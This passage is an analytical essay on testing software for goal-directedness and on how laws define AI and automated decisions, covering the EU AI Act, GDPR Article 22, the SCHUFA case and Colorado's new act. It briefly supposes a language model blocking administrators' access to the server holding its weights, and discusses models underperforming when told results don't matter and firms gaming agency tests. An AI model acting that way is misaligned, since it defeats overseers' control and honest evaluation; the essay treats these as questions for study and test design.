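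MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 40 squares where a program tries to reach a corner without going over a cliff. They had programs make between 10% and 90% of their moves at random, and the scores fell almost to zero as the randomness increased. At 10%, the score was 2.4 if the tester assumed the program was pursuing the game's own reward, but about 26 if an algorithm searched for the reward that best fitted its moves. In a second experiment, the programs played perfectly while the target area grew from one square to four. The score for the game's own reward fell from 38 to 19, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing it.

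These numbers would make a legal threshold hard to set. Suppose a law covered every program that scored above 10. A program that has four options on each move, picks the best one 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly gains about 0.95 per move. An inspector would conclude that the law applied after watching eleven moves, but not after ten. Averaging the score per move would solve this, but then one perfect choice would count for as much as a plan carried out perfectly over a month.

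### Applying the idea to language models

A language model's own text is a poor basis for this kind of score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if a tester considers enough possible goals, any program that always responds the same way to the same situation looks perfectly directed towards its own actions. The tester therefore has to measure effects outside the text.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by giving models a goal and asking how fully they used their abilities to achieve it:

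GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In this invented example, random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17.5 cm. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.6. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring a block.

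They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Each measurement of the simulated blocks was imprecise, but the models could repeat it any number of times. Every model measured less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

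The score still doesn't measure danger, because it is relative to ability. A weak model could score 1 while a much more capable one scored 0.6 and did more damage. The deployer can also influence the result. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in its standing instructions that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse. The most important limitation is that Everitt and colleagues measured only goals they had given the models. A regulator worried about software pursuing aims its owner never intended would also need to test for other goals.

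### Intent behind a single act

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts definitions from criminal law that can be used to judge a single act, such as the flour-buying agent's false price. A program directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee by its own estimates that its action may cause the result, and aims at that result. The result doesn't have to be likely, so an assassin who hits someone from so far away that a miss was likely still intended to hit them.

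Ashton also covers means and side effects. Suppose someone puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber directly intends the explosion, because it is a necessary means to the payout. The passengers' deaths are a side effect, but the bomber knows they are almost certain if the plan works, and so intends them indirectly. Lawyers call this oblique intent. By the same reasoning, the flour-buying agent that knew the true price intended to mislead the mill, as a means to its discount.

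The condition about aims is the weakest part of Ashton's definition. If a program has no explicit aim, Ashton would infer one whenever another available action was less likely to cause the result. A self-driving car could always reduce the risk of a crash by staying in the garage, so, read literally, the definition would mean that the car intends to crash every time it goes out. Ashton recognised that avoiding bad outcomes must be balanced against the car's task. A court that did this would come close to asking whether the risk was reasonable, which Ayres and Balkin would have it ask without considering intent.

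Later work has made parts of this more formal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines direct intent in a way that meets several of Ashton's criteria but doesn't count side effects as intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), a companion to Ashton's paper, does count them, and its definition doesn't require knowing the program's utility function. That could help a prosecutor who can show which outcomes a program predicted but not its ultimate goal.

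### What a regulator would have to decide

The tests need different kinds of access, and each leaves something for the tester to choose. The table lists ways to avoid the tests. Most are inferences from how the tests work, but Ashton raised the one in the last row.

| Test | What the inspector needs | What someone must choose | How a firm might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and actions | Possible goals and mechanisms, and their priors | Offer a short script that fits the record |
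| Kenton and colleagues | Power to change what actions lead to | Variables, and whether training counts | Submit a fixed version and retrain it later |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Ability to run different programs in the same setting | Possible goals, and which outcomes to measure | Add random moves, or arrange an easy test |
| Everitt and colleagues | Tests of each ability the task requires | The task and its parts | Discourage the model in its instructions |
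| Ashton | The program's own predictions and aims | Which alternatives were available | Use a program that makes no explicit predictions |

Some of these tricks would have drawbacks for the firm. Random moves make a product worse, and a firm that permanently stopped retraining its software would have changed the activity itself. Discouraging instructions have less of a drawback, because the firm can remove them after the test. An inspector could respond by testing, without warning, the version that customers use.

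The choices in the third column are harder to eliminate. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on what else is in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on such choices, starting with where an observer draws the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

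In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's weaker examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so nobody can tell whether it wants this or is moving at random. If every move led to the same outcome, the CliffWorld score would be zero for any mouse, which seems sensible. A better objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply food, and its behaviour may not show which. They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other must work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. A similar problem arises between the flour-buying agent and the mill.

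Examining a model's internal activity doesn't settle whether it is an agent either. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an experiment in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directed models from this activity. The classifier still needs examples that someone has already labelled as goal-directed, and it can't by itself distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it.

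Even so, lawmakers can use a measure that depends on conventions. A regulator could publish a standard test environment, a list of goals and a set of priors, so that every firm would face the same calculation. But none of these papers shows that software above a certain score causes more harm, and until someone does, even a precise threshold would not be a good guide to risk.

The tests look more promising when a regulator already knows which goal it is worried about. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to the server holding its weights. Testers could build a copy of the server, vary whether blocking access helps the model finish its task, and see whether its behaviour changes. They would need to justify one suspected goal and one environment, but wouldn't have to decide whether the model is an agent in general. Some other fact,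 such as the model's size or use, could determine which developers must run the test.

### Degrees of agency without a formula

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They list four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- how far it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so;
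- how directly it affects the world, without a person in between;
- how far it behaves as if designed to achieve a measurable objective;
- how far it makes connected decisions towards a goal or predicts over a long period.

In their example, someone using a search engine for a literature review has to choose the queries, read the papers and take notes, while someone using a more agentic system only has to provide the topic. They also distinguish agency from the ability to run unattended. A factory robot may work for long periods without an operator, but they don't regard it as having agency because it follows a set routine and affects only the product. Calling a system agentic also doesn't shift any responsibility away from the people behind it.

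The mathematical tests mostly concern the third property. An inspector could often check the first two from the program's instructions, its access permissions and the points at which a person must approve an action. This makes the list easier to use than a formula, although a firm could make the second property appear weaker by having a clerk approve every action without reading it.

But Chan and colleagues don't say how to weight the four properties or at what level a law should apply. They were trying to anticipate harm, which required neither, but a regulator would need both. Simply adding up the properties would probably rank the lender's file-tidying agent above the points table that refuses loans.

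## Laws that apply to AI systems

Without a reliable test of agency, lawmakers who regulate this kind of software have mostly defined artificial intelligence instead. Many of their definitions derive from two sentences that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019.

### Human thought, techniques and goals

Until November 2023, the OECD described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", with varying levels of autonomy. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces how this wording spread and changed. In November 2023 the OECD replaced the human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives". It added "content" to the outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative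 AI, and wrote that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. It also noted that some systems keep adapting after deployment.

The new wording on objectives brings the definition closer to the intentional stance. An inspector can find a human-defined objective by reading the software's specification, which means taking the design stance. The OECD meant "implicit" objectives to include both those that follow from rules a person has set and new ones that a system learns. Somebody usually has to watch what the system does to find out what it has learned to aim at.

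Two definitions dominate American federal law. The older one is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reprint it with a commentary by Mark Dalton, a former cybersecurity engineer for the US Navy. Software counts as AI if it fits any of five descriptions:

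- a system that handles unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception or planning;
- a system whose makers designed it to think or act like a human;
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

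The phrase "designed to act rationally" is about as close as a statute has come to Dennett's intentional stance, which also starts by assuming that the thing is rational. But "designed" makes the test depend on the makers' plans rather than the software's behaviour. A trading program that its makers meant to be rational would qualify even if it traded foolishly. A program that unexpectedly began to pursue goals would have to qualify under another description. Trincado Castán, drawing on Schuett, also points out that rationality has no obvious threshold, since nobody has settled how often a system must choose the best action.

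Dalton thinks the definition is broad enough to include conventional automation, and says this suited the Pentagon because it gave a huge bureaucracy a shared vocabulary and helped to justify spending on many kinds of project. The main danger was "AI washing", in which a supplier calls ordinary software AI to attract money. Regulators have the opposite problem, because suppliers have a reason to avoid the label when it brings duties instead of funding. A definition written for budgets may therefore work badly in a safety law.

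The newer federal definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), dates from a 2020 act on national AI policy. It repeats most of the OECD's 2019 text, including the human-defined objectives, and adds three steps: the system perceives an environment, turns what it perceives into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to formulate options. In the Aspen handbook, the legal scholar Nathan Walker welcomes the definition's avoidance of comparisons with human thought but criticises it for omitting the word "generate". The three steps also fit some software awkwardly. The lender's scoring model, for example, receives a row of numbers about an applicant, and it is unclear whether that counts as perceiving an environment.

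South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. Its separate definition of an AI system resembles the OECD's and refers to given goals.

China has mostly regulated particular kinds of service. Rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those behind personalised feeds and rankings, took effect in 2022. Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023, and apply to "models and relevant technologies" that can generate text, pictures, audio or video. Trincado Castán asks whether a spreadsheet that draws charts is a relevant technology. It probably isn't, since the rest of the measures deal with training data and labelling, but the definition alone doesn't rule it out. Regulating by service means that drafters don't need a general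 theory of AI, but they have to write new rules whenever a new kind of service appears.

| Definition | Compares software to human thought | Names techniques | Ascribes goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | No | No | Yes, human-defined |
| OECD, 2023 | No | No | Yes, explicit or implicit |
| EU proposal, 2021 | No | Yes, in an annex | Yes, human-defined |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Only in a recital | Yes, explicit or implicit |
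| US section 238(g) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one description of five |
| US 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | No | No | Yes, human-defined |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No | Yes, for an "AI system" |
| China's generative AI measures | No | No | No |

### How the EU gave up its list of techniques

The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to keep ordinary software out of a legal definition of AI. In its first proposal, in April 2021, the European Commission tried to do so by defining AI as software that worked towards human-defined objectives and that developers had built with a technique listed in an annex. Part (a) of the annex listed machine learning. Part (b) listed logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Part (c) listed statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation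 methods.

Part (c) caused much of the trouble, because a lot of everyday software uses statistics or search. Trincado Castán recounts that one critic thought it would cover virtually every present or future computer program. Prominent critics who found the definition too broad included companies and trade groups such as Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope. Estimates of the cost of complying ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, though people disputed those too.

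Other groups, such as the campaigners at AlgorithmWatch, found the definition too narrow. They argued that a bad automated decision does the same damage whatever technique produced it, and some suggested renaming the law a "Software Act". Even those who wanted a short list disagreed about what to include. Some would have kept only machine learning, because its results are hard to explain. Others replied that expert systems can be dangerous because their explanations are plausible, which leads users to trust wrong answers.

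In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the annex. Its definition named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and required the system to infer how to achieve its objectives. The cut was smaller than it looked, because the Council had moved several techniques from part (c) into the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not rules. The examples there included logistic regression, a statistical method from the 1950s. The Council also wrote in a recital that AI should not include systems that use only rules written by people.

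The European Parliament's June 2023 definition of AI named no techniques and largely copied the OECD's, although a draft opinion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed covering little more than machine learning. The Parliament also replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, a few months before the OECD did the same. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thought the new wording was a mistake that invited science-fiction scenarios of machines with aims of their own. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had in mind the more ordinary case of a self-driving car, which has the explicit objective of getting from A to B and the implicit objectives of not hitting pedestrians or breaking traffic laws.

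In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on a text close to the Parliament's, with the OECD's latest additions. The definition in Article 3(1) of the final Act has seven elements. An AI system (1) runs on a machine, (2) has some autonomy by design, (3) may adapt after deployment, (4) has objectives, stated or unstated, (5) infers from its input how to produce results, (6) produces results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and (7) can affect a physical or virtual environment.

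Most of these conditions exclude very little software. All software runs on a machine, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on what "infer" means. Recital 12 of the Act links inference to learning, reasoning or modelling, and states that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The lender's points table fits that exclusion well because its numbers came from credit managers.

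### Objectives that an observer deduces

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a fuller interpretation of the definition in the EU's AI Act. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

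Paragraph 24 distinguishes explicit from implicit objectives. A developer writes explicit objectives into the system, for instance as a cost function, a formula for how bad each error is. Implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system", and can arise from its training data or its interaction with its environment. Deducing a goal from behaviour is a use of the intentional stance, so the stance is part of this definition of AI.

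The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. This distinction would be useful in a law about agents, where the worry is often that a system's working objective has drifted from the purpose its owner intended.

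The stance plays almost no role in Article 3(1), though. A system needs some objective, but nobody has to show that ascribing one makes its behaviour easier to predict. Even the lender's points table could meet this requirement, since an observer might deduce from its refusals that its objective is to avoid bad payers. The Commission doesn't specify whose deduction counts when observers disagree, but that gap is harmless here because hardly any software will fall outside the Act for lack of an objective.

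### Expert systems in, chess out

The hard cases are about inference. In paragraph 39 the Commission accepts expert systems, inference engines, and search and optimisation methods as AI. Its example is an early program for medical diagnosis that draws conclusions from symptoms using knowledge that doctors supplied. Paragraphs 42 to 51 then exclude four groups of software:

| Excluded group | The Commission's examples |
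|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Faster weather simulations, sharing out satellite bandwidth; the text also mentions linear and logistic regression |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
| Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb | A chess program that uses minimax |
| Simple prediction systems | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |

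A law about AI may cover a different set of programs from a law about agents. A minimax program searches through the possible moves and picks the one that leaves it best off if its opponent always chooses the most damaging reply. It closely resembles the machine Dennett used to introduce the intentional stance. People predict such a program by its goals, yet it can fall outside the EU's definition of AI. A trained spam filter, which few people would predict in that way, is one of the Commission's examples of what falls inside the definition.

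The exclusions are also hard to reconcile with paragraph 39. Minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 includes search. The Commission observes that the chess program can assess a position without having learned from data, but an expert system doesn't learn from data either. Some medical expert systems count as AI and others don't, since paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Commission seems to distinguish expert systems, which reason their way to conclusions about new cases, from basic data processing, which carries out fixed instructions. A developer could describe a program of 200 "if this, then that" rules either way.

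The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected within days of the first publication. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three complaints, and the sentences it quotes are still in the July text. One complaint is that logistic regression remains within the Act whenever it helps to make decisions about people, although it appears in paragraph 42. Another is that the guidelines contradict recital 12. Under the recital, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing, but the Commission holds that some systems can infer without going beyond it.

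ICCL also objects to the reasons for the exclusions. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing, while ICCL argues that a method's age should be irrelevant. This objection is reasonable, because a method can treat people unfairly for decades. The Commission also excludes systems "due to its performance" if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. Read literally, this would exempt an elaborate neural network that predicts no better than a simple average, so a vendor could avoid the Act by selling a model that performs poorly.

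Banks had a direct interest in paragraph 42 because lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that the guidelines excluded systems based on this method, as the financial sector, most notably banks, had requested. But the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. If the exclusion were as wide as Bertuzzi's report suggests, the Act would classify credit scoring as high-risk without covering one of the most common ways of doing it.

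### A benefits screener

An invented case shows why careful readers disagree. A city's benefits office has 20,000 old claims for housing support, each of which a caseworker marked as valid or invalid. A contractor fits a logistic regression to them, and the resulting program estimates the probability that a new claim is invalid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −3 + 1.2 × (missing document) + 0.8 × (moved in the past year) + 0.6 × (irregular income)

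Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies to the claimant and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a missing document who has recently moved gets z = −1.0 and a probability of 27%. If their income is also irregular, z rises to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. The office stops payment and opens an investigation when the probability reaches 30%, so it would do this to the claimant only if their income is irregular.

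| Element of Article 3(1) | Does the screener have it? |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes |
| Some autonomy by design | Yes, it produces a score that no person has specified |
| May adapt after deployment | It doesn't, but this is optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, to fit the old claims as closely as possible |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Disputed |
| Outputs such as predictions | Yes |
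| Can influence an environment | Yes, payments stop |

The case that the screener infers is straightforward. The contractor chose which facts to include, but the old claims determined the numbers 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The rules were therefore not written solely by people, and recital 12's exclusion doesn't apply. The European Commission counts supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, among the techniques that make software AI. The screener learned from caseworkers' labels in much the same way as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam.

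The argument that the screener falls outside the Act rests on paragraph 42, whose grammar is ambiguous. The paragraph excludes systems that improve optimisation or that speed up and approximate older optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The quoted words might be examples of the excluded systems, which would put the screener outside the Act. They might instead be examples of the older methods, in which case the paragraph excludes only tools that make a regression run faster and does not apply to the screener.

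ICCL cites paragraph 45 in support of the narrower exclusion. That paragraph distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting its decision-making model, and fitting a regression to old benefit claims creates a decision-making model. The office's lawyers could cite the passage on long-established methods in reply, or argue that three weighted facts are just a basic statistical rule. But most of the Commission's examples of such rules are plain averages, and the screener does more than calculate an average.

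On balance, ICCL's reading is better. The Act lists assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, non-binding guidelines can't narrow the Act, and the Commission's worked examples of excluded optimisation concern weather and satellites, not decisions about people. Still, a lawyer could advise the office the other way in good faith. If the screener is an AI system, the high-risk duties will apply unless the provider can rely on one of the Act's exemptions. If it isn't, the Act imposes no duties, though data protection law still might.

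Suppose the contractor tries to avoid the question by rounding the weights to 12, 8 and 6 points and putting them in a spreadsheet that flags any claim with 22 points or more, which yields exactly the same flags as before. This would probably fail under the Commission's approach. The Commission considers a system's whole life, including the building phase, and reads "infers how to generate outputs" as mainly describing that phase. The same reasoning could also defeat the lender's plan to copy a trained model's scores into a lookup table.

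But a second office might have an identical spreadsheet that its caseworkers wrote from experience, and the Act wouldn't cover it. An inspector couldn't distinguish the two by testing them, and would need records of where the points came from. Claimants with the same three facts would lose their payments in both cities.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation, amended the AI Act in July and postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as benefits and credit scoring by 16 months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) is a timetable of the main dates, which its researchers updated in October 2026.

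| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, some of which depend on training compute |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening benefit claims |
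| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Europe's standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the AI Act's definition of an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the same Article 3(1) as before, although the amendments clarified another term, "safety component". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks their main effect was to give Brussels more time. That is certainly true of the regression dispute, and the postponement also makes it less likely that a court will have to decide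 it soon.

### Whether to define AI at all

Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and name its main sources, rather than start from a definition of AI. These sources could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as acting on the physical world. In his view, a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to last. He surveyed existing definitions of AI and concluded that they fail the most important of these requirements.

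For the benefits office, this might mean a rule about any software that scores claims for public support. The rule would cover both cities' spreadsheets, and nobody would have to interpret paragraph 42. The proposal is weaker where the risk comes from a particular technique. A rule about reinforcement learning would need its own definition, would still have borderline cases, and would go out of date if developers found another way to get the same behaviour.

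In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how good existing definitions of AI are using VADER, a scheme that scores a definition against seven premises. A definition should avoid technologies that will become obsolete, treat market sectors equally, use unambiguous technical terms, be objective, cover all AI, and exclude both work from other fields, such as engineering, and software that isn't AI. A definition that favours some sectors, or covers engineering or ordinary software, is rated "critical risk". Other failures are rated "revision needed". They scored the OECD's two definitions and proposals from the United States, the UK, the EU and Brazil, and none passed.

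Both OECD definitions of AI were rated as critical risks. The 2019 text was so broad that it covered thermostats, the mechanical governors of steam engines and business dashboards, yet it missed generative AI. The 2023 revision covers generative AI but is still too broad. Excluding thermostats from a definition of AI is evidently no easier than excluding them from a definition of an agent, a problem that has troubled Dennett's readers for decades.

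The EU result is less useful because Bezerra and colleagues scored the 2021 proposal rather than the final Act, and their paper gives two different verdicts on it. In the results table they rate it "revision needed", but in the introduction they report critical risks in every country. The final Act is close to the OECD's 2023 text, which scored badly, but recital 12 would probably exclude the thermostat.

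VADER recommends adding a list of techniques that only AI uses, although the EU had tried a list and found that nobody could agree on its contents. It also treats a definition as objective if it describes AI as rational behaviour, meaning the pursuit of goals by an autonomous agent, but Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about measuring goal-directedness suggest that this is one of the less objective choices. A more fundamental problem is that VADER favours definitions that match what computer scientists call AI. A definition that leaves out the second city's spreadsheet would do well by that standard, even if the spreadsheet stops the wrong people's housing support.

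In the closing chapter of the Aspen handbook, the lawyer Nicholas Garcia points out that discrimination, deception and unsafe products all existed before AI, so a law can often address them directly. A law tied to the technology of its day may also become hard to apply as technology changes. American telecommunications law developed around telephone circuits, and officials later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Garcia adds that statutes on AI already rely on companion terms, such as "deployer" or "consequential decision", to settle who has which duties. Those terms might sometimes be enough without a definition of AI, though he thinks many laws will need one.

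Trincado Castán argues that the AI Act can use a general definition because it identifies dangerous software in a later step, based on what the software is for. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. If that is right, a broad definition would require most firms to do little more than check a list of uses.

He also sees value in one definition for many laws. If each statute had its own, the same program might be AI under one and ordinary software under another. The Commission has since withdrawn his main example, its proposed directive on liability for AI. But the wording has spread in other ways. The Council of Europe used the OECD's definition in its draft convention on AI, and Colorado drew on the revised version for its 2024 AI Act.

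These replies deal with over-inclusion much better than with under-inclusion. If the risk depends on how software is used, it is hard to see why software that screens benefits claims should have to count as AI before the law covers it. Trincado Castán answers that lawmakers left ordinary software out deliberately, since they could have used an existing legal definition of software if they had wanted to include it. This does not show that leaving it out was wise.

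A better justification would come from the duties themselves. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data. This makes sense for the first city, whose old claims may reflect the caseworkers' prejudices, but not for the second, which has no training data. A duty to test for unfair refusals would suit both.

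## Laws that apply to automated decisions

An older kind of law would cover both cities' spreadsheets, because it applies to any decision made by a computer, however the program was built. France passed an early one in January 1978, when the typical program was a set of hand-written rules on a mainframe. The act barred judges from using an automated profile of a person to assess that person's behaviour. Officials and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

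A legislature that regulates automated decisions can avoid defining AI, but it has to specify how large a part the software must play in a decision for the law to apply, and what a person must do for the decision to count as theirs. Most later disputes have been about one of these two questions.

### Decisions based "solely" on a computer

The EU's 1995 data protection directive spread the milder French rule across Europe. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the word "solely" but dropped the condition that the processing be meant to evaluate someone. Article 22 covers both the lender's points table and the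 trained model, provided that no person is involved in the refusal.

A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a statute authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the firm must let the person give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

The obvious way for a firm to avoid rules on automated decisions is to have an employee approve each decision. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance in 2018, under which human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and looks at the relevant data. The guidance helps when one firm handles the whole process, but in consumer credit one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

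SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant whom the court papers call OQ, and the lender turned OQ down. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because applicants could question only the lender, which couldn't explain the score, while the agency that could explain it wouldn't have to.

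The judgment makes "solely" less of an obstacle for applicants, because Article 22 can now cover a score even when a loan officer is involved, if the bank nearly always follows the score. But the Court didn't define "strongly", and whether a score meets that test depends on how the agency's customers use it. If an agency sold the same score to a bank that refuses 98% of low scorers and to another that refuses 55%, it would probably have made a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's. The agency couldn't tell the two cases apart from its own records.

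In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. The case arose after an operator refused someone a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, separately from the amendments to the AI Act. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception must show that automation was necessary, which is difficult if a loan officer could have made the decision. The proposal would let the lender use the exception even if a person could have decided. It would also rewrite the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, rather than as a right not to be subject to them. Neither change would alter what counts as an automated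 decision, so SCHUFA's scores would still qualify, but more lenders could lawfully act on them without human involvement.

### Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a test taken from the 2018 guidance. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify. The larger change is that firms may now generally make solely automated decisions if they tell people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

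Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, covers a much wider range of systems but applies only to the federal government. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, including rule-based systems, regression and neural networks. A department that uses one to decide about someone must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The effects range from brief and reversible at level I to permanent at level IV. Software may decide alone at level I, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

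Such a broad definition is tolerable because it imposes few requirements when the stakes are low. An official who uses a simple eligibility checker must fill in a form and meet some basic duties. Heavier requirements depend on how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

### Colorado tries both

Colorado legislated first about AI and then about automated decisions. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone or were a substantial factor in it. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, and the harm it addressed was discrimination. The legislature repealed the act before it took effect, which was due to happen on 30 June 2026 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Legislators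 introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to Proskauer. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new act covers more software than the old one and demands less of the firms that use it. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that the act isn't limited to AI and reaches many technologies that employers used long before the current AI boom. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* calls it "decidedly narrower" because it omits the old act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Because the scope and the duties changed together, Colorado is a poor test of the new trigger. Nobody can tell whether businesses accepted it on its merits or because the duties had shrunk.

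The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) builds its scope from three definitions, all of which have to fit:

- ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual.
- A consequential decision affects someone's access to, or terms for, one of seven things: education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential public services or benefits.
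- An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

The criteria here do not include learning, inference or goals. The lender's points table, trained model and document-chasing agent would all qualify if their output contributed to a loan refusal.

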